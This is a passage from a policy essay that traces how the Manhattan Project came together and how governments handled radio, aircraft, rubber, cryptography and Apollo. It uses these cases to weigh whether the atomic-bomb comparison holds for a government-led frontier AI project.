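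A year later the programme was close to losing its case for more money. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, complained that Briggs was too slow, and Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the programme. The reviewers reported in May 1941 that a bomb was possible eventually, but certainly not before 1945. A second panel, which Bush had asked to look at the engineering, said in July that it could not promise any immediate applications. Bush expected the country to join the war soon and wanted results that would matter in it. He also had to pay for radar and anti-submarine research.

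### The British report

Bush changed his mind within days of the second panel's report, when a draft report by Britain's MAUD Committee arrived from London. The British government had set up the committee, whose name was a code name, in 1940 to study whether a bomb was feasible. Building on calculations by two refugee physicists, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, the committee estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in roughly two years.

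The American reviewers had written only about bombs that used slow neutrons, which might blow the metal apart without doing much damage. In their report, the British explained why fast neutrons would work, how much material a bomb needed and which process they would use to make it. They also reminded readers that Germans had discovered fission, and that a large part of a leading institute in Berlin had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940.

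The British findings nearly got lost because Briggs had locked his copy of the report in a safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian member of the MAUD Committee, flew to the United States in August to find out why nobody was responding. He discovered that key American physicists had never seen the data, and he won over Lawrence in person.

Bush was in a stronger position by then, because in June 1941 Roosevelt had created the Office of Scientific Research and Development and made him its director, reporting directly to the president. On 9 October he described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without permission. A month later, a third Academy panel broadly agreed with the British. It could only estimate that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and it thought separating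 enough would cost $50 million to $100 million.

Bush sent the report to the White House ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt replied in January 1942 with a handwritten note that said "OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

Gosling seems right that the essential pieces were in place at that point and that no single decision created the project. Pearl Harbor removed the limits on funding, but the president had already agreed to find the money, and the scientific case had been persuasive since the summer. Fear of Germany had existed since 1939, but it hadn't been enough without a credible technical plan.

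### The Army takes over

Bush's office worked through contracts with universities and companies and let scientists run their own research, according to *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), an essay from the Washington policy group SCSP. This worked well for laboratory research, but making a bomb also required factories. In May 1942 Bush's advisers compared four ways of making the explosive material, couldn't tell which was best, and recommended pursuing all four. Only the Army Corps of Engineers had experience with construction on that scale, and the armed forces could also keep the work secret. Roosevelt approved the Army's involvement in June.

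The first few months went badly. Colonel James Marshall, whom the Army chose to lead the work, set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. But he delayed buying the Tennessee production site that the scientists wanted immediately. He and his deputy couldn't get a top priority rating for scarce materials, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the soldiers and Bush's scientists.

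In September the Army put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in overall command. Within two days he had acted to get the site and secured a higher priority rating. He told the scientists that even wrong decisions were better than none. He also recruited the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium, a new element that forms inside a nuclear reactor and could replace uranium-235 in a bomb. DuPont's managers warned him that large-scale production by 1945 was unlikely even under the best circumstances.

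On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to start design and construction, the day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December.

### How the project worked

Groves was short of time and had plenty of money, so he paid for several unproven methods at once. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium with giant magnets. Another was designed to force uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, which nobody yet knew how to make. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium. Groves skipped the usual small trial plants and fixed the designs before the research was finished.

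This caused a lot of trouble. The first set of magnets short-circuited so badly that Groves shut them down in December 1943, and the gas plant still had no workable barrier. In July 1944 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to abandon its simpler design for a plutonium bomb, which would have fired one piece of the metal into another, because the reactor-made plutonium would have melted before the pieces met. The laboratory switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

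Any one of these failures might have ended a project with a single plan. Oak Ridge eventually ran its uranium through several processes in turn, with one plant's slightly enriched product feeding the next. The Manhattan Project wasn't quite a single project, and it benefited from that, because one of these processes came from outside it. Roosevelt had told the Army to exclude the Navy, but a Navy physicist, Philip Abelson, had gone on developing a separation method that Bush's advisers had passed over. Groves learned how far Abelson had got only in 1944, from a letter by Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. He then ordered a plant about twenty times the size of Abelson's.

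Private companies did most of the building and ran the plants, but the government owned the sites, as it did at Los Alamos. Stone & Webster built the magnet plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company, operated it. Union Carbide operated the gas plant. DuPont was still sensitive about accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, so it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war.

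The contractors also influenced the reactor design. The first large Hanford reactor started up in September 1944 but lost power after a few hours because a by-product of fission was absorbing neutrons. DuPont's engineers had insisted on including many extra fuel tubes, which some scientists had called excessive caution. The extra tubes let the reactor run at a high enough power to overcome the problem.

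Groves compartmentalised the work so strictly that many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Los Alamos was a partial exception. Physicists refused to join as commissioned officers under a military chain of command, so Groves promised that the laboratory would stay civilian at first, and the Army never militarised it. Oppenheimer also held regular meetings where the scientists could discuss the whole problem, because he thought this would help them solve it faster.

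Secrecy also applied to Congress. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money came from funds the president could spend at his discretion. Members of Congress who asked about the plants, including Senator Harry Truman, were rebuffed. A small group of members later learned enough to approve the spending and keep their colleagues quiet. Truman got a full briefing only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945.

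### Cost and workforce

Bush guessed in December 1942 that the expanded project would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, but so few people knew about the project that hardly anyone could object to the overrun. About 80% of the money went to building and running the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, while Los Alamos, which gets most of the attention in popular accounts, received 4%.

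The total was a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. The B-29 bomber cost more, at about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. But the atomic spending was concentrated in a short period. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on when a crash programme for AGI might succeed, puts the peak at about 0.4% of GDP. Monthly accounts from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission support this estimate. They show $939 million of spending in 1944, when national output was roughly $224 billion, with a monthly high of $111 million in August.

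The workforce grew just as fast. Using a formerly secret personnel report, Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the bomb had existed only on paper. This commonly quoted figure understates how many people took part because workers kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month, and those who quit most often cited illness, a move elsewhere, another job or the conditions. The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. Only a couple of thousand employees were at Los Alamos at any one time.

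### The German threat

The Americans believed they were behind Germany, where fission had been discovered. Germany had excellent physicists and seemed to have a head start of two years or more. The United States had little reliable intelligence about German progress until late in the war, so the people in charge assumed the worst.

Germany never had a serious production programme. German scientists researched fission, but their government never settled on a coherent strategy or committed the necessary money and people. An American intelligence mission code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe and established in 1944 that the work hadn't got beyond the laboratory. The German effort had foundered by the middle of 1942, so the race was effectively over before Groves took command that September.

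It would be unfair to blame anyone for not knowing that in 1942. A German bomb would have been a catastrophe, and even a small chance of one justified a large effort. That reason is harder to use for the period after Alsos reported, when the project didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany had no bomb, and hardly anyone followed him.

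Part of the explanation is that Japan was still fighting. When Groves briefed George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, in August 1944, they acknowledged that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready and that Japan would then be the likely target. Wellerstein also points to a change in the weapon's purpose. The project began as a way to deter a German bomb, but as the investment grew, people in charge came to assume that the United States would use the weapon whether or not its enemy had one. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in this. In June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago asked for the bomb to be demonstrated in an uninhabited area before it was used, but the government's advisers rejected the request. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard, who had helped start the project because he feared a German bomb, was by then more afraid of an American one.

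The Soviet Union had also become a reason to continue. In May 1945 the committee advising the secretary of war on atomic policy concluded that the United States should try to keep its lead in case relations with other countries got worse. By then the government was close to having a new weapon and had several possible uses for it, so the work continued even though the original threat had disappeared.

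### Britain joins, and loses its place

When Roosevelt proposed cooperation in October 1941, British officials were in no hurry to merge their programme with the less advanced American one. A year later the Americans had moved ahead and no longer needed much help, while Britain couldn't afford to build huge plants in the middle of a war. For part of 1943 the Americans withheld information from the British.

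Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to merge the British and American efforts in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. Britain sent its scientists to work inside the American project, and each country promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide Britain's share of any postwar industrial benefits. The project gained some very good physicists, and Britain gained knowledge it couldn't have bought, but not a lasting share in the programme. Congress cut off the exchange of information in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

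### The spies at Los Alamos

One of the British scientists was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the theoretical group at Los Alamos in 1944. According to Gosling, he had been passing nuclear information to the Soviet Union since 1942. The Americans had relied on British security checks, which had failed to catch him. Two Americans at Los Alamos, the teenage physicist Theodore Hall and the Army machinist David Greenglass, also gave away details of the plutonium bomb, so Soviet scientists could compare the spies' accounts.

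When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin seemed barely interested. Soviet intelligence had known about the project for nearly three years, much longer than Truman had.

This weakens the idea that a single government project keeps secrets well. Wellerstein argues that the secrecy kept information from Congress and the public but not from Stalin, and that Germany and Japan learned little mainly because they had hardly any spies in the United States. Because the bomb designers worked together, a single well-placed traitor could also describe most of the weapon. But the open discussion that helped Fuchs also helped the laboratory solve implosion in about a year, and it isn't clear that Oppenheimer could have achieved that speed without the risk. We also can't know whether several separate programmes would have leaked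 less. They would have needed more people who understood the whole bomb, and Fuchs had started spying in Britain, before he joined the American project.

Even with the stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to build its own plants. Its programme began in 1943 as a small laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme and gave control to Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police and could draw on prison labour. Wellerstein cites an estimate that the programme used about 600,000 people in all, a similar share of the population to the American project. It tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Historians usually credit the spies with saving a year or two. The Soviet scientists also knew from the start of the crash programme that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known until July 1945.

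Bush and Conant had forecast this fairly well in September 1944, when they told the secretary of war that the lead over other countries would last three or four years at most.

### The monopoly in law

When the war ended, the Army was running a secret industry under wartime powers, and Congress had to decide who should control it. The first bill, which the administration backed, would have given the military a strong presence on the governing commission and made breaking the security rules punishable by ten years in prison. Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge organised against it. They had put up with military control during the war, but they wanted to talk to one another again. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon wrote the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

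McMahon's Act handed the project to a commission of five civilians. The dispute had been over whether soldiers or civilians should run it, and neither bill proposed leaving the field to private companies. The Act made the commission the owner of all fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of almost every plant able to make it. It also prohibited patents on atomic weapons. Companies could still work as contractors, as General Electric did when it replaced DuPont at Hanford.

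Under the 1946 Act, information about making atomic weapons or fissile material, or about using that material to produce power, was secret from the moment it existed unless the commission released it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Normally, a government document is secret only if an official decides that it is. A physicist working alone at home, with no government money, who discovered something new about atomic bombs would have created a secret that the law forbade her to share. The penalty for giving such information to a foreign power could be death.

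Congress loosened the government's monopoly in 1954. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bombs, so secrecy protected much less than before. Electricity companies and equipment makers wanted to build nuclear power stations, and the Soviet Union and Britain were already building them. In December 1953 President Eisenhower had called at the United Nations for international cooperation on peaceful uses of atomic energy, but American firms could hardly take part while the law stopped them from owning a reactor or learning how one worked.

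The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the commercial part of the field to private companies. They could own and run reactors under a government licence and had a route to the information they needed, but they couldn't own the nuclear fuel until another law passed in 1964. The government kept the born-secret rule and its monopoly on weapons, which only it wanted to buy.

### What came together in 1942

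Roosevelt had been afraid of a German bomb for more than two years before the project took its final form. By the end of 1942 several other things were also true:

1. The country was at war. Roosevelt could spend huge sums without a debate, and a company like DuPont could hardly refuse him.
2. Officials believed that a hostile state was ahead of them and might use the weapon first. It didn't matter for the decision that this was false.
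3. The science was ready for engineers. Levin and Maas argue that the government could have spent even 40% of GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet have divided the problem into tasks. By 1942 scientists could list the main tasks, and different teams could work on them at the same time.
4. The main obstacle was a set of enormous plants with no commercial customers, so no company was going to build them unless the government paid.
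5. Bush could go straight to a president who was willing to decide alone, and almost nobody else knew enough to object.
6. The experts were already working for the government. By October 1941, SCSP reports, the work of Bush's office involved 78% of the country's leading physicists.
7. Nobody owned the field. Universities had done the research with foundation grants and then government contracts, so the Army had no profitable business to buy out and no shareholders to fight.

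## What happened to other technologies that governments thought vital to security?

Officials have worried about many technologies besides the atomic bomb, and have usually responded with something less drastic than a government monopoly. In the American cases below, the government's responses included running an industry in wartime, helping to set up a private national champion, pushing rivals to share patents, trying to suppress research, and hiring thousands of contractors.

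### Radio: from Navy control to a private champion

Radio was the only way to reach a ship at sea. It was also a country's main backup if an enemy cut its undersea telegraph cables, as Britain did to Germany in 1914. The British company Marconi dominated commercial radio in the United States through an American subsidiary, and the US Navy disliked depending on it.

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the country's commercial radio stations. A 1912 law allowed this in wartime. Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and he lost in the Supreme Court. Several companies held patents on different parts of a modern radio, so none could legally build a good one. The Navy got around this by telling manufacturers to use any patents they needed and promising to cover infringement claims.

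Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, then asked Congress to make the Navy's control of radio permanent. But the war had just ended, and few people wanted to prolong wartime controls. Amateur operators and the Marconi company opposed the bill at hearings in December 1918, and members of Congress were annoyed to learn that the Navy had already bought many of Marconi's stations without asking them. The committee dropped the bill, and the Navy returned the remaining private stations to their owners in early 1920.

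By then the Navy had found another way to keep radio in American hands. In the spring of 1919, General Electric was about to sell its long-distance transmitter, the best available, to Marconi. Naval officers persuaded General Electric not to, and that October it instead created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. RCA's rules limited foreign shareholders to 20% and required its directors to be American, and a naval officer attended board meetings for the government. General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse soon agreed to share their radio patents, with RCA at the centre of the arrangement.

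RCA gave the Navy a radio company that was under American control but that the Navy did not have to own. RCA's founders had planned to sell transatlantic messages, but within a few years broadcasting turned radio into a consumer industry, and RCA's hold over the patents came to look like an ordinary monopoly. The Justice Department sued in 1930, 11 years after the Navy had helped create the company, and in 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in it.

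### Aircraft and rubber: shared patents, separate companies

The United States had hardly any modern military aircraft in 1917, and its manufacturers were fighting over patents. Wright-Martin, which owned the Wright brothers' patent, wanted royalties that other companies considered far too high. Officials feared that the threat of lawsuits would keep manufacturers from building planes on a large scale.

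In March 1917 Congress provided $1 million to buy the aircraft patents, by compulsion if necessary. The manufacturers preferred to make their own deal and formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association that summer. Members could use one another's patents for a flat fee of $200 per aircraft, most of which went to Wright-Martin and its rival Curtiss. Critics complained of an "aircraft trust", but the attorney general approved the arrangement. The companies kept their own factories and went on competing. The pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department had it dissolved.

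The patent agreement didn't produce an air force quickly. American factories built thousands of training planes, but few American-built combat aircraft reached the front before the war ended. Historians disagree about how much the patents had held back production. The factories also had almost no experience of making military aircraft in large numbers, and a patent agreement couldn't change that.

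The government used a similar method for synthetic rubber in the Second World War. After Pearl Harbor, Japan cut the United States off from its main source of natural rubber, in Southeast Asia. Standard Oil controlled important patents on synthetic rubber through a cartel agreement with the German chemical company I.G. Farben. According to O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020), Standard had given the Germans one of its own processes in 1937 while refusing to reveal it to the US Navy.

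The Justice Department brought an antitrust case, and the 1942 settlement required free patent licences for anyone who asked until the war ended. It also covered technical know-how, which mattered because I.G. Farben had handed over the patent on another type of rubber without explaining how to make it. The government paid for and owned most of the new rubber plants, but it didn't merge the private companies that ran them, and it sold the plants in the 1950s.

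### Cryptography: how the government lost its monopoly

Cryptography, the science of codes, started much closer to a government monopoly. Until the 1970s, almost all serious American research on it took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA worried that if strong encryption spread, it could no longer read other countries' messages. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis on the politics of strategic technologies, describes how the agency tried to stop that spread.

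In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Three researchers at MIT soon turned it into a working system called RSA, after their initials. None of the five had any connection to the government's secret research, so the NSA couldn't simply order them to keep quiet.

The National Security Agency (NSA) also tried to restrain university research on cryptography. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the country's university research, that federal law gave the NSA sole control over work on cryptography. Fred Weingarten, the official in charge of the foundation's computer research, questioned this, and the NSA settled for reviewing grant proposals. The foundation warned that even this wouldn't work well, since the findings that worried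 the NSA most tended to turn up by accident in theoretical computer science.

In the same year an NSA employee warned a professional engineering association that papers at its next conference might break the law. Several universities backed their researchers, and the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA used a law on secret inventions to issue orders blocking patent applications from two researchers outside government. It withdrew both orders after public protests.

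The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, argued in 1979 that encryption research should be "born classified", like atomic research under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but Congress never agreed. The most the NSA got was a voluntary scheme in which academics sent it their papers before publication. Many academics took part, and the NSA suggested changes to fewer than 10% of the papers. It later persuaded Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, a scientist at the company, but a reviewer who objected leaked the paper onto the internet.

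#### Weaker products

The NSA also tried to make sure businesses used encryption it could break. In the 1970s the government adopted an IBM design as the national standard after the NSA insisted on shortening the design's keys by more than half. In 1998 a civil liberties group broke the standard with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build.

The best-known attempt was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip would encrypt phone calls well, but the government would keep copies of the keys so that police and intelligence agencies could listen in with legal authority. Companies could choose whether to use it, and the administration offered easier export rules to those that did.

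The government received 320 public comments on the Clipper proposal, and all but two were negative. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also opposed it. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a phone that American agencies could unlock, and researchers at AT&T found an easy way for users to get around the key system. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices to stimulate demand, but companies sold fewer than 8,000 others. A second version, in which private firms would hold the keys, did no better.

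Export controls on encryption lasted longer. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but could usually export only a much weaker kind. By the early 1990s this was hard to justify, because an industry count found 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. Some American companies were using foreign subsidiaries to supply strong encryption. The government took most commercial encryption off its munitions list in 1996, and in 2000 it let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption after a review.

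#### Why control failed

The main reason is that cryptography needed little equipment. Anyone who wanted to make a bomb had to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, which gave the government something physical to control, but a mathematician needed only an ordinary computer, or just paper. Universities could also afford the research without the NSA's money.

Commercial demand made encryption harder for the NSA to control. Banks and computer companies needed strong encryption for their own security, so every restriction harmed American businesses that could complain to Congress. Because foreign companies sold similar products, the restrictions did less and less to keep encryption away from other governments.

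The NSA could no longer decide who had strong encryption, but it kept some influence through its money, secrecy and many willing partners. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it was collecting data from large technology companies, some of which cooperated willingly. Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak method of generating random numbers the default in its products. The NSA also became a customer, approving publicly known algorithms for classified information and paying $25 million to license a private company's patents.

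### Apollo: one programme, thousands of contractors

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in April 1961. A rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead, and American politicians feared that other countries would decide the Soviet system was ahead. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade.

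The job of landing astronauts on the Moon went to NASA, a civilian agency that Congress had created in 1958. It had already absorbed the government's aeronautics laboratories and the Army's best rocket engineers. NASA chose the design and managed the work, and private companies built nearly all the hardware. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third, and Grumman built the lunar lander. NASA estimated that 400,000 people at some 20,000 companies and universities worked on Apollo at its height.

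These companies stayed separate and competed for the contracts. The armed forces and intelligence agencies also kept their own rockets and spy satellites. Apollo was therefore a single moon programme within a larger, more divided space effort.

Levin and Maas put Apollo's peak cost at about 0.4% of GDP, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Chessen and Martell give 0.4% as the annual cost of both programmes, which is too high for Apollo. It cost about $25 billion between 1961 and 1973, or closer to 0.2% of GDP a year.

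Even so, big scientific projects not driven by military rivalry have received far less money. Levin and Maas estimate that the Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of $400 million a year, whereas 0.4% of American GDP would have been about $80 billion. They also mention the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative, an early attempt at something like AGI that ran from 1983 to 1993. It spent about $100 million a year and failed because the science wasn't ready.

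Apollo had many critics. Former president Dwight Eisenhower thought the moon race was a waste of money, and polls in the 1960s often found that more people wanted to cut spending on space than to increase it. Unlike the bomb project, Apollo was public, so NASA had to defend its budget in Congress every year. That budget peaked in the mid-1960s and was already falling when the first astronauts landed in July 1969. Having won the race, the United States had less reason to keep paying. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and the final crew left the moon in December 1972.

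### What the comparative studies found

Leung's thesis is the most systematic comparison of cases like these. To find technologies that resembled AI, she looked for high economic value, importance to national security and a wide range of uses. She scored seven candidates and chose the top three: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Nuclear technology scored high on economic value and security but low on range of uses, so she left it out. She studied the three chosen technologies in the United States, which led in many important technologies for much of the twentieth century.

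She found that the government typically pays for much of the early research, then companies take over both the funding and the innovation. As they do, the government comes to depend on buying from them and tries harder to stop them from selling the technology to rivals, usually through export controls. In biotechnology, for example, the government was mainly interested in economic growth until the anthrax attacks of 2001. It then tightened the rules on dangerous research and paid companies to develop defences against biological weapons, but it didn't take over the industry.

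Aerospace fitted the pattern least well. Leung argues this is because most aerospace companies, including newer ones such as SpaceX, can't survive without government contracts. A government can steer an industry without owning it if it is the industry's main customer. Encryption and biotechnology companies earned most of their money elsewhere, so the government had less power over them.

Leung predicted in 2019 that the US government would exert more control over AI, through tools such as export controls, and that researchers would lose influence. But her model deserves some caution. She revised it using the same three cases that she then used to test it, so a good fit was likely. Her scores also depend on judgement. She rated microprocessors low on relevance to security, which looks odd now that advanced chips are among the main things the US tries to keep from China. And because she left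 out nuclear technology, her study can't explain why a government would create a monopoly like the one of 1946.

Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from merging or cooperating in ways that harm competition, so it could be an obstacle to combining AI labs. O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI when he published his study, searched the legal literature for every American case in which national security had clearly influenced an antitrust decision. He found 11 between 1916 and 2015.

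In seven of them, security and economic considerations conflicted. Security generally took priority in all four conflicts that arose between 1940 and 1972, although O'Keefe's explanation for one of them is speculative. Economic considerations took priority in two of the three later ones. Presidents were involved in five of the seven.

When the US government put security ahead of antitrust law, it was usually lenient towards companies. President Roosevelt suspended most antitrust enforcement from March 1942 until the summer of 1945, because the armed forces complained that it was interfering with war production. The case most like a consortium of AI labs came in the 1950s, after Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry. The US government wanted American oil companies to join a consortium to produce Iranian oil. The companies agreed on condition that they got immunity from antitrust law,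 which the Justice Department gave them even though its authority to do so was doubtful.

By contrast, the US government broke AT&T into several companies despite the Defense Department's objections. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the Senate that AT&T's telephone network was the most important one serving the country's strategic forces, and he urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case. President Reagan sided with the Justice Department, and the breakup soon went ahead.

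Security officials sometimes want to stop companies from merging. Defence contractors merged in large numbers after military spending began to fall in 1985, and the antitrust agencies allowed the great majority of these deals. By 2015 the Pentagon thought the mergers had gone too far and wanted its own power to block them, but it gave up after the antitrust agencies objected.

O'Keefe thinks the shift towards economics is real, because from the late 1970s courts and officials came to see antitrust law as mainly a way to protect consumers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, similarly treats national security as relevant to a competition case if it affects competition. But O'Keefe admits that his sample is small, that he may have missed secret discussions, and that the trend could reverse if security became as pressing as it was in the mid-twentieth century. His cases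 suggest that antitrust law wouldn't stop a president who badly wanted the labs to cooperate. None of them shows a government using antitrust law to force companies to merge.

### Which features went with consolidation?

The table compares the technologies in this section with the atomic bomb. The sample is small and chosen by hand, and every case is American.

| Case | Main customer | Cost of taking part | Result |
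|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Government | Enormous | Government monopoly |
| Apollo | Government | Enormous | One government programme, many separate contractors |
| Synthetic rubber | Government, in wartime | High | Government-owned plants, several operators, later sold |
| Radio | Navy in wartime, then the public | Moderate | Temporary Navy control, then a dominant private company |
| Aircraft, 1917 | Government, in wartime | Moderate | Shared patents, separate companies |
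| Biotechnology | Businesses and the public | Moderate | Private companies under tighter rules |
| Cryptography | Businesses and the public | Low | Government monopoly collapsed |

Officials came to see all of these technologies as security matters, so that view alone can't explain why the results differ. The government took most control where it was the main customer and the work cost more than any company would spend by itself. Both of the strongest cases had both features, so the table can't show which mattered more. War also helped the government take control, but the wartime controls on radio and rubber didn't last once private customers wanted the product. Only the bomb led to a lasting government monopoly, and it was the only product in the table that the government didn't want anyone else to own.

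## Does the comparison with the atomic bomb hold for AI?

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the race for AI "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The government was the bomb's only customer and had to pay for it, whereas frontier AI has many private customers and investors. The comparison holds better for the physical materials needed to build each technology, but only until the product is finished.

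### Uranium and chips

Advanced chips play a role in AI similar to that of the enriched uranium and plutonium that the government controlled after 1946. Few companies can make them, a frontier training run needs a huge number of them, and large data centres are hard to hide.

Hardly anyone outside the weapons programme wanted uranium-235 in 1946, so the government's monopoly on it took little away from other businesses. The chips that train AI models, by contrast, also run those models for customers, so a government that claimed them for its own project would interrupt services people pay for. Controls on chips are also less complete than controls on uranium. Chessen and Martell point out that China can partly make up for American export controls by using more of the older chips, getting more out of each chip, and drawing on its abundant data.

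The comparison gets weaker once a model has been trained, because the atomic precedent understates how damaging a leak would be in AI. Soviet spies couldn't steal the plants that made the plutonium, but someone who copies a model's weights can skip the training run. They still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train. Controlling chips is therefore a good way to limit who can train a frontier model, but it does little to limit who can use a stolen one.

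### Decisions about release

AI companies also distribute their product on purpose, which nobody has done with nuclear weapons. Gibbons thinks people who compare the two have paid too little attention to this difference.

She finds part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere in the world. The head of a frontier lab can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually help someone harm millions of people. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch, members of Congress have proposed limiting it for a first strike, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

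A nuclear launch, though, could kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, while the harm from a released model would come later, if some people use it to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with such threats.

A single government project could provide that time, since it would control when it released its models. But it would concentrate the decision even further, from several chief executives to one programme and perhaps one president. A law requiring government approval before each release would also provide that time, and would leave the labs separate.

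### Customers and knowledge

The Manhattan Project had no customers, whereas an AI lab can have a large business. Anthropic's revenue was more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Chapman, 2026, *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion*). A government that took over a lab like this would have to either run a commercial service inside a security programme or stop selling access. If it stopped, it would lose the income and a source of training data, since labs use people's interactions with one model to improve the next.

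This commercial demand is also why the people who know how to train frontier models work for companies, which keep their methods secret from one another and from the government. By contrast, most of the leading physicists were already working for the government before the Manhattan Project began.

The historian Adam Tooze thinks this difference matters most. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, he writes that AI has deep geopolitical effects but grew out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he also suspects that people choose historical comparisons because they are comforting. Most people who bring up the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it. The comparison may still hold, but this is a reason to check it one feature at a time.

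### The money

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $28 billion in 2025 dollars. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is about 54 times the cost of the bomb. The shares rose 17% by the end of the day, which raised the valuation to about 62 times that cost. Nine days earlier, the company had been aiming for a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, or 46 times the cost.

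These multiples are slightly unfair, because a valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, whereas the $28 billion is what the government spent on the Manhattan Project. The valuation would matter a great deal if the government wanted to buy the company. A better comparison for spending is the $81 billion that Anthropic raised by selling the shares, which is almost three times what the Manhattan Project cost.

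The economy has also grown since the war. The project cost nearly 0.9% of a single year's national output, and the same share today would be about $270 billion. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis by Berg and Ho (2025) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the project's peak share of output would be $122 billion a year today. For the Apollo years, Berg and Ho use a peak of 0.8%, or $244 billion. This is twice the share Levin and Maas give, because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's spending.

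Private companies already operate on this scale. Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic alone has nearly $901 billion in infrastructure commitments. If the company spread them evenly over seven years, it would still pay about $129 billion a year.

| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total cost in 2025 prices | 28 billion |
| Manhattan Project, total cost as the same share of today's economy | 270 billion |
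| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share | 122 billion |
| One year at NASA's peak share | 244 billion |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | 81 billion |
| Anthropic's infrastructure commitments | 901 billion |
| Anthropic's value at the offer price | 1.5 trillion |

A government programme that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would therefore have a yearly budget similar to what one company might be spending. The US government could still offer what companies can't easily buy, such as priority for scarce equipment, quick access to electricity and protection from foreign spies. But a lack of private money isn't a reason for a single project unless investors pull back. Some investors do fear a bubble, and Anthropic hasn't yet made a profit.

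### How large a training run could a national project manage?

Berg and Ho tried to work out what a US government project could do if it combined the private sector's AI chips and spent about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They weren't predicting or recommending such a project.

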